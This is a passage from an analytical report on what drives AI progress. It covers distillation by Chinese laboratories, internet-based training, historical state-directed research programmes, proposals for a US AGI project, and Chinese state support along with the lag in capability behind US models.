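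DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how large the benefit can be. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 47.0% on a mathematics competition when the researchers trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when they trained it on R1's solutions instead, not far below R1's own 79.8%. Smaller models benefited less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 28.9%.

Distillation needs little data compared with pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

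Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is poor because the savings vary greatly between benchmarks. Distilled models may also do well on the skills their developers targeted and worse on others, such as recalling facts. A laboratory still seems to need its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model.

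How much of their progress Chinese laboratories owe to distillation is disputed. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from US models. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation.

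China's foreign ministry called the accusations "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's view that distillation is common practice and that the US has politicised a normal commercial issue. In this reply, China disputes more clearly that the conduct was illegal than that it took place.

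Independent reporting confirms that distillation is widespread. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) published a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

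Evidence that companies used distillation doesn't show how much of their progress it explains. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also says distillation is probably only part of the explanation. It points to designs that save compute, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which a model compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones.

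The public evidence therefore doesn't support the word "much" in the committees' finding. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and no outsider has the data to do that. Distillation very probably shortened the lag and may explain a large part of some models' benchmark scores, but it can't explain methods such as GRPO that US laboratories had not published first.

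Attempts to stop distillation may provide a partial test of how much it matters. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect it. If they succeed and the lag grows, distillation was probably important. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the US tightened its limits on chip sales to China in the same period.

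### Training over the internet

Some open developers hope to overcome their shortage of compute by combining machines in many places. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of updates is about 20 gigabytes, which takes nearly three minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine their changes. In DeepMind's experiments, the method cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. Prime Intellect, a US start-up, released an open version and used it to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents.

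| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 |

Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet, using somewhat more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A thousandfold gap in compute equals about five years of growth at the historical rate of about 4.1 times a year. Decentralised projects would have to grow much faster than frontier training runs to catch up.

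Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because the machines can generate attempts separately and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in decentralised training, used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, which started from an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. But it found a single cluster of 512 chips more practical for INTELLECT-3, a larger model released later that year and its most capable. INTELLECT-3 started from a model by Z.ai, so Prime Intellect relied on another laboratory to pay for the pretraining.

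## What state-directed research programmes have achieved

State-directed research has worked well when governments could define the result they wanted and planned to use it themselves. Government AI programmes in the 1980s mostly missed their goals, but private companies that relied on similar methods failed too. No state-directed programme has built a frontier model, so there is only indirect evidence of how quickly one could.

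### Wartime research in the United States

In June 1940, President Roosevelt approved a plan by the engineer Vannevar Bush to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the agency that grew out of this plan, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. OSRD chose the problems, hired universities and companies to solve them, and organised the work differently for each problem.

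| Problem | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | One large laboratory improved successive designs | Over 100 radar systems |
| Atomic bomb | Five ways of making the fuel, in parallel | A successful test in July 1945 |
| Penicillin | Growing it from mould and synthesising it, in parallel | Mass production from mould; synthesis failed |
| Malaria | Many firms and universities tested over 14,000 compounds | Troops used a drug that already existed |

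In May 1942, the five methods of making bomb fuel looked about equally promising. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all of them before any had worked at scale. If each method had an independent 40% chance of success, backing all five instead of one would cut the chance of failure from 60% to 8%. In 1943 the programme dropped two methods and continued with three.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. Discovering that a bomb was possible cost far less than making enough uranium and plutonium for one. OSRD had spent only $19 million on fission research, less than 1% of the project's eventual cost, before it handed the work to the Army in 1943.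 Most of the project's money paid for production plants.

The Manhattan Project was planned in a less orderly way than its reputation suggests. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes research showing that the project's managers combined trial and error with parallel trials and did not follow fixed phases. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* uses the project as an example of how managers can proceed when they cannot foresee what will go wrong.

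Pursuing one approach can also slow work on another. Companies made 425 million units of natural penicillin in December 1943 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000 patients. But some may have invested more slowly at first because they feared that synthetic penicillin would make their new plants worthless. The synthesis programme failed during the war, although its findings helped chemists develop important new penicillins in the 1950s.

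The malaria programme's best result also came too late for the war. The programme helped develop chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war. During the war, atabrine protected the troops. Companies had sold it before the war, and the programme's research showed that it was safe.

These programmes had advantages that others might lack. Much of the basic science already existed, the military knew what it needed, and the government would buy whatever worked. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project with US research on energy technology after the oil crises of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years and the Manhattan Project $22 billion, but observers generally consider the energy programmes less successful. They had conflicting goals, such as low cost and environmental protection, and their results had to appeal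 to private buyers.

The wartime record cannot show that governments discover things faster than companies, because no company was trying to build an atomic bomb and so the Manhattan Project has no private equivalent to compare it with. People also tend to choose famous successes as models. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the history comes from participants who wanted to influence later science policy. Bush himself advised caution about using wartime methods in peacetime.

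### Three AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The United States and Britain, worried about falling behind, started their own large programmes in 1983.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Parallel computers that reason from stored knowledge |
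| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military uses |
| Alvey (UK) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | A stronger computer industry |

For the Fifth Generation project, MITI set up a central institute, ICOT, which brought together engineers from competing companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the staff at around 100 young engineers. ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives the consequences. For example, if the programmer writes that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, and adds a rule defining grandparents, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandmother.

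Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another when it reaches a dead end, which is hard to coordinate across many processors. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), ICOT therefore switched to languages that commit to the first rule whose conditions hold and discard the alternatives. This made parallel computing simpler but gave up Prolog's built-in search for other solutions.

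ICOT built what it set out to build. Its own 1992 account, *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, describes a prototype with about 1,000 processors that ran some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) also judged the technical results favourably. But the computers did not become products. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) claims that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to commercialise ICOT's hardware.

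The main reason was probably the choice of special-purpose hardware. Ordinary microprocessors improved every year because a huge market paid for their development. If microprocessors double in speed every two years, a special-purpose machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in less than seven years unless its makers keep improving it. Buyers would also have had to rewrite their software in an unfamiliar language.

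The project's most lasting result may have been its effect on the people who worked on it. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, argued in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) that it had trained a generation of researchers. Engineers from rival companies worked together, used electronic mail and published internationally, which was all unusual in Japanese industry at the time. Tick called his opinions "unsubstantiated" and admitted that these contacts might weaken with age. He thought a permanent research institute could bring the same benefits without the pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

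The US programme, Strategic Computing, came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It planned three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Each depended on simultaneous progress in chips, computer vision, speech recognition and reasoning from stored rules. In their 2002 history *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how hard it was to connect these technologies. A delay in one held back every application that needed it.

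The vehicle followed a test road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour but was far from the battlefield scout the Army wanted. DARPA shifted its attention to faster computers and abandoned the goal of general machine intelligence. The programme still helped pay for early parallel computers and for self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van from camera images in the late 1980s. ALVINN was closer to today's AI than the hand-written rules that much of the programme relied on.

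Under the Alvey Programme, the British government paid half of companies' research costs and all of universities' for joint projects in chips, software, user interfaces and knowledge-based systems. In an official evaluation published in 1991, Ken Guy and colleagues found that the programme had strengthened research and collaboration but had not made the industry more competitive. By then, Fujitsu of Japan had bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. Better research alone could not supply the products, investment and customers that British companies lacked.

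### The choice of method

All three programmes put a lot of money into systems that used rules written by people, and these systems proved hard to extend and maintain. Later progress came mostly from systems that learn from data. Private companies made the same mistake, so it is not good evidence that governments choose especially badly. American firms such as Symbolics sold expensive computers specialised for Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. Their market collapsed in the late 1980s, when ordinary workstations became good enough. The comparison is not completely independent, because many of these firms' customers had government research money, but the firms' own investors also believed in the method.

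MITI had done better with an earlier project that set out to improve an existing product. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) notes that this project, which the ministry largely funded and coordinated, had helped Japan dominate the market for memory chips. Companies already knew what a better memory chip was and had customers waiting for it, whereas the Fifth Generation project tried to leap ahead of the United States with a kind of computer that nobody had yet shown to be useful.

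State direction can make a wrong choice more harmful by committing many companies and researchers to it for ten years. MITI planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, so it could change how the computers worked. But logic programming was part of the project's definition, which made it hard to conclude that another approach was better.

### How DARPA let methods compete

DARPA's speech research, some of which belonged to Strategic Computing, avoided this problem. From the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne organised the work around common tests. DARPA chose a task and a scoring method, and every team received the same training recordings. The US standards agency, now called NIST, then sent out recordings that the teams had not heard, scored the teams' transcripts and published the results. The teams met afterwards and explained their methods to one another.

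The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the transcript has three wrong, one missing and two added, the word error rate is 6%. Anyone can calculate it the same way, so a team could not use an impressive demonstration to hide a weak system.

An early task was to recognise spoken questions about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system recognised 94% of the words under one standard set of grammatical constraints. When systems became good at such tasks, DARPA moved on to newspaper text and then to telephone conversations. Teams without DARPA funding could also enter, including groups from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

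Statistical methods that learned from recordings did better in the tests than rules written by experts, and DARPA did not have to know in advance which would win. Researchers extended the same kind of testing to text search in 1992 and later to machine translation. In 2005, a statistical system from Google came first in translating Arabic and Chinese into English. DARPA also helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which has distributed speech and text collections to researchers since 1992.

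These evaluations were state-funded, open and competitive, so they are the clearest AI example of state direction and openness working together. State money may not have been essential, since computers became faster and recordings more plentiful in the same period, and the NanoGPT speedrun now uses much the same arrangement without a government programme. But companies had less reason to pay for shared data in the 1980s, when speech recognition made little money.

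Common tests also favour methods that improve the current score over very different approaches, which usually score badly at first. The computational linguist Kenneth Church argued in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that his field had taken the easy gains from statistics and neglected what linguistics could still contribute. Test designers can also measure only what they can define, and success is easier to define for transcription than for original research.

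### The Genesis Mission

The largest current US programme is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for science. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it has the much broader goal of doubling the productivity of American research and development. It has also added several goals in quantum technology.

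According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other support. In late November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for the 2027 fiscal year, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft proposed up to $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

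The Genesis Mission's main product so far is a shared computing platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a recorded demonstration, which disappointed some of the audience. Researchers from laboratories, universities and companies will be able to use government datasets, simulation tools and frontier AI models through a single login. Much of the remaining work is unglamorous, such as cleaning up old data. Files that researchers can download may lack the labels and consistent format needed to train AI systems.

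The department has also made 278 awards to research teams from 342 institutions. These used $250 million of a planned $293 million, including $60 million for a project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. ExecutiveGov later reported $159 million for 12 larger projects, in areas such as fusion, rare-earth extraction and chip design. That is far more than the $43 million left in the original plan, so the two totals may overlap or the budget may have grown, and adding them would be misleading.

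The Genesis Mission relies on private models and directs most of its effort towards scientific applications, so its results will not show whether a government can build frontier models faster than companies. Success would show that AI speeds up research in energy or biology, while disappointing results could be due to poor data or too little money. The mission could still affect AI progress indirectly, for example by making chip design faster.

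### The case for a central AI project

Some people want the US government to go much further. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the national security state will become heavily involved in AGI around 2026 or 2027. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the argument on security grounds, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US laboratory.

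A national project could also combine compute that companies now divide among themselves. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run this would allow. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. The chips would run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of 16-bit calculation:

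0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Here 2.2 × 10^10 is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware can perform, and 8.64 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 100 days. Berg and Ho also added up the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway, which gave 3 × 10^29 operations. Their main estimate is a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 400 times their organisation's estimate for Grok 4. Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, slightly more than the largest nuclear power station can produce. They thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used emergency powers to set priorities.

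The budget assumption is generous because it is based on a peak share of 0.8% of US GDP for all of NASA during the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service puts the peak for Apollo alone at 0.4%, the same as for the Manhattan Project. At 0.4%, the project would have $122 billion a year, and the calculation above would give 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The $5 billion committed to the Genesis Mission is about 4% of that annual budget.

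The date is no longer realistic, because no such project has begun and only a year remains. The estimate also leaves out delays that money can't easily remove. Developers have to test a design at several smaller scales before they risk a huge run, and each test depends on the results of the one before. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start the project, but it would also threaten the supply of chips.

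Even without new spending, merging existing compute could make the largest training run four to five times bigger, which Berg and Ho equate to about a year of growth in compute. In the LLaMA families that Ho and colleagues studied, this would add about 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly five months of recent progress at the frontier. A government can get this gain only once, and after that the project would have to grow as quickly as the private laboratories would have. Global AI investment in 2025 was already more than twice the yearly budget that Berg and Ho assume.

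### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Other proposals would share the project among countries. They take their name from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which 12 countries founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest accelerators alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" do not agree on what it would do:

- LAION, a German non-profit, called in 2023 for a public facility with about 100,000 AI chips to train open models.
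- Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a secure international consortium in the same year, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI.
- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared Europe's planned "AI gigafactories" to CERN in February 2025. These are very large data centres for companies and researchers to share.

LAION's proposal would make research more open, while the consortium would make it more secret and eliminate the consortium's competitors. The two should therefore affect the speed of progress very differently, and the consortium is partly intended to slow it.

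A shared facility with 100,000 chips once seemed ambitious, but that scale is now ordinary. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed, running them all at 40% of that speed for 100 days gives about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4's estimated training compute. Such a facility would help academics enormously but could not overtake the leading companies through compute alone. Newer chips would increase its compute, but the companies would benefit from them too.

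### Whether a central project would be faster

A central project might commit all its resources to one method. This risk is especially high for the pooled run that Berg and Ho describe, because it puts nearly all the compute into one model. The managers could instead divide the compute among five teams with different designs. Each team would have 4 × 10^28 FLOP, still 80 times as much as Grok 4, and its model would score about 6 index points lower than the single run's if their designs worked equally well. That loss seems reasonable when nobody knows which design is best. There is a precedent at CERN, where two teams with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, share the largest accelerator and independently found the Higgs boson in 2012.

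Dividing the compute would not guarantee a variety of methods. A government would probably recruit its managers from the leading laboratories, which already use similar methods, and five versions of the same transformer might fail for the same reason. A private market has a similar problem, but a start-up with an unusual idea can approach many investors, while one committee might be able to reject the idea for an entire central project.

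Slow procurement is a serious objection to state-directed research in peacetime. MIT's radar laboratory started work in November 1940, months before its contract was final, and the Manhattan Project could claim scarce materials ahead of other users. The Genesis Mission, by contrast, still had no 2027 budget a year after its launch. Gross and Sampat think a new agency with clear authority can act quickly because it inherits few procedures, and they note that existing health agencies struggled to change course during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government could copy that feature of OSRD, but probably only if a crisis persuaded legislators to accept less oversight.

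Governments can also speed up research by buying the products that work. During the pandemic, the US government's Operation Warp Speed supported several vaccines at once and paid for factories before trials had finished. It had one clear goal, and the government was the main customer. It would be harder to tell when a central AI project had succeeded because AGI, unlike a bomb, has no agreed test.

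Researchers at competing AI laboratories now keep many methods from one another. A secret merged project could let them share everything internally, but it would stop outsiders from checking and extending the work, and the studies of genes and engineered mice suggest that such restrictions reduce later research. Poor exchange of information between British and American teams also contributed to the wartime penicillin programme's failure to synthesise the drug. For AI, the additional loss might be smaller than in 2020, because leading US laboratories already publish little about their best models.

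Secrecy also doesn't reliably protect a lead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the American test. The project was more successful at keeping its work secret from Congress, whose leaders approved almost unlimited money for it in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it. That helped the project move fast, but it also meant that almost nobody outside could have stopped it if the scientists had been wrong.

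## China: state support, private laboratories and the gap with the United States

China's government sets national goals for AI and subsidises the companies that pursue them, but private companies build the country's leading models. On tests of general ability, those models have recently trailed the best US ones by about six to eight months. That gap is weak evidence about the effects of state direction, because Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips and less money than US laboratories, but have the advantage of following their lead.

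### What the state provides

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, gives the economic targets for that year as an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. A newer programme, AI Plus, promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and scientific research. Chan, who led the RAND study, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a technology that improves many sectors and are not aiming for AGI. Goals like these leave companies free to decide how to train their models, an arrangement that Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show."

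The state also invests in AI start-ups, and its best-known national fund for them has $8.2 billion. Large companies spend much more of their own money. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing, more than six times the size of the fund.

Local governments give companies vouchers to rent computing power. According to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), these are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang province has offered to cover up to about $1.1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model, $200,000 pays for 100,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of what it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. A voucher can therefore help a start-up adapt an existing model but can't pay for a frontier training run.

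Larger projects aim to make better use of the country's data centres. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a national computing network, part of an infrastructure project that China's main planning agency launched in 2021. The network is meant to share capacity between regions. A related plan moves data processing to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper.

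Procurement mostly supports Chinese chipmakers. The government uses purchasing rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to guarantee some demand for chips from Huawei and other domestic firms. Brookings reports that when the United States relaxed its limits on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect these firms. This may make China less dependent on foreign suppliers in the long run, but it probably slows model development in the meantime. RAND found in 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

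The Chinese state both supports and controls AI. Since 2023, developers have had to file generative models with regulators before offering them to the public, which typically takes two to five months. Filing probably explains little of the lag behind US models, because developers rarely file again when they update a model. American Affairs contrasts the filing requirement with the approach in the United States, which regulates algorithms lightly but makes physical construction harder. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the economy and China's technological position.

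### Who builds the leading models

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 filings for AI services in China up to November 2025. Private companies dominated both the development and deployment of models throughout this period. State-owned companies filed much less. The computer maker Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and government agencies mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers.

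The registry counts each family of models once, so all of DeepSeek's versions together carry the same weight as one hospital's chatbot. It also leaves out military research and systems that companies use only internally. The filings can therefore show that the state does not dominate public AI services, but not which models are better or whether the government has a secret project.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that regards Chinese AI as a security threat, lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu as China's strongest AI developers. All seven are companies, but their ties to the state differ.

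DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund and at first avoided outside investors, including the state. In June 2026 the security publication War on the Rocks reported that DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. DeepSeek preferred investors who could provide both money and computing infrastructure, which suggests that a shortage of chips led it to turn to the state. A US House committee had claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek already had state ties. According to CyberScoop, the evidence included its membership of a state-sponsored development zone in Hangzhou and links to Zhejiang Lab, a state laboratory. Membership of such a zone is weak evidence that the government directs a company's research.

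Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its online shopping and cloud businesses. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) notes that US and European regulators have raised concerns about Alibaba's alleged ties to state bodies, which the company denies. Alibaba was also an early investor in Moonshot, paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company.

**Zhipu** has closer links to public institutions. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, founded it in 2019, and funds backed by several city governments invested about $250 million in March 2025. But it has since raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that its value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion by mid-July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Selling 1% of its shares at that price would raise more than twice what the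 city funds invested.

State laboratories were more prominent a few years ago. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, co-founded Zhipu. Shanghai AI Laboratory still builds general-purpose models, but it based its 2025 science model, Intern-S1, on Alibaba's Qwen3. These laboratories now seem to contribute more by training researchers and doing specialised work than by building the strongest models.

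### What government data does for companies

The best causal evidence on Chinese state support comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies develop more commercial products after they gain access to government data. A company that supplies software to a police force may be able to train the software on street-camera video, then use what the company has learned in products for shops.

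The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a company's first police contract "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They used official software registrations to count new products. Their design, called triple differences, compares output before and after a contract and then compares that change between the two kinds of contract:

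y_it = γ_i + α_t + Σ β2_T × T_it + Σ β1_T × T_it × Data_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of commercial products that company i has released by half-year t. γ_i captures permanent differences between companies, and α_t captures changes that affect them all. T_it marks how long before or after the contract the observation falls, Data_i is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one, and ε_it is the remaining error. β1_T is the effect of better data.

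Three years after a contract, companies had released an estimated 5.8 additional commercial products if the contract was data-scarce and about 7.7 if it was data-rich. The difference of 1.9 products (95% interval about 0.8 to 2.9) equals 20.2% of the companies' output before the contract. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%, so government work did not crowd out commercial work.

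Police forces did not award these contracts at random, and the companies that won data-rich ones were older and better funded. But the two groups had similar trends before their contracts, and the results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for companies' age, funding and earlier output, or for the contracts' value and tasks. A greater weakness is the count of products, which gives a major advance the same weight as a minor variation and relies on a program that sorted products by customer with a median accuracy of only 72%.

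These results probably don't carry over to language models. The Chinese state owned far more video of faces than any company could collect, but language models learn mostly from public text. In a later essay, Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and US laboratories pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, web content. The study still shows that a government can speed up commercial development when it controls a scarce input and buys the product, much as the US government did with wartime radar.

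### What government investors choose

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,863 government venture capital funds with $912 billion in total. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies, mostly through other funds. This is far more than the $8.2 billion national fund, but the study identified AI companies with keywords such as "big data" and "automation", and much of the money it counted went to businesses unrelated to frontier models. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

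Government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did. Privately backed companies had produced about three times as much software by the time of the investment. Government-backed companies then increased their output by around 500% by the end of 2023. This was faster growth than privately backed companies achieved, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total. The same increase in output is a larger percentage for a company that starts small. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 24 grows by only 300% but adds almost twice as many products.

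Private investors also tended to follow the government. Among companies that received both kinds of money, the state invested first in about 71% of cases, and private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly. The government may be good at finding promising companies in places that private investors overlook, since its funds are spread more evenly across the country. But private investors may simply want to back companies with political support, whether or not the technology is good.

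The study describes patterns and does not estimate what would have happened without the money. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost or exceed those of other policies, and warn about corruption. Their results make it less likely that the state simply wasted its investments, but do not show that the investments sped up AI research.

### Waste and competition between provinces

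The evidence of waste is clearer in computing. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle, because local governments and investors had rushed to build data centres without enough suitable customers. Idle chips are a greater loss for a country that can't freely import more. Connecting data centres through the national network may help, but old or badly connected chips will still be hard to combine into one large training run.

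Some of this waste comes from a lack of central direction. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes more than 30 provincial governments backing rival AI companies, often in conflict with national priorities. In its AI plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions, not national security, as the reason for its investments. Backing many companies, like backing rival teams inside a central project, helps discovery only if they try different methods.

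Chinese AI companies compete fiercely on price. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and in 2026 DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut for V4-Pro. Low prices reward efficient designs but leave less revenue for research. They also suggest that Beijing is not coordinating the industry, since a planner would hardly want its leading companies to erode one another's profits.

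### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that US developers have built every frontier model on its capability index since 2023. In its comparison of the two countries, which covers 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag of any single model is much less certain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was anywhere from just under five months to about a year behind, depending on where its true score lies within its interval.

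Government institutes report similar figures for newer models, although they use different tests:

| Source | Chinese model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to nearly 7 months |

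The fall from eight months to six between the two CAISI evaluations is too small to establish a trend. However, more Chinese companies have reached the front of the domestic field. CAISI (2025) noted this in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking became the strongest Chinese model. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, and CAISI published a preliminary comparison with US models. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's cyber skills from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so that estimate is a poor basis for judging whether the gap has changed.

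Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion, that the distance between the top US and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and puts the gap at 2.7%. A small percentage can still mean a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, for example, a model 2.7% below GPT-5 is 4 points behind, or about three and a half months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Percentages also mean little on that index because its zero is arbitrary.

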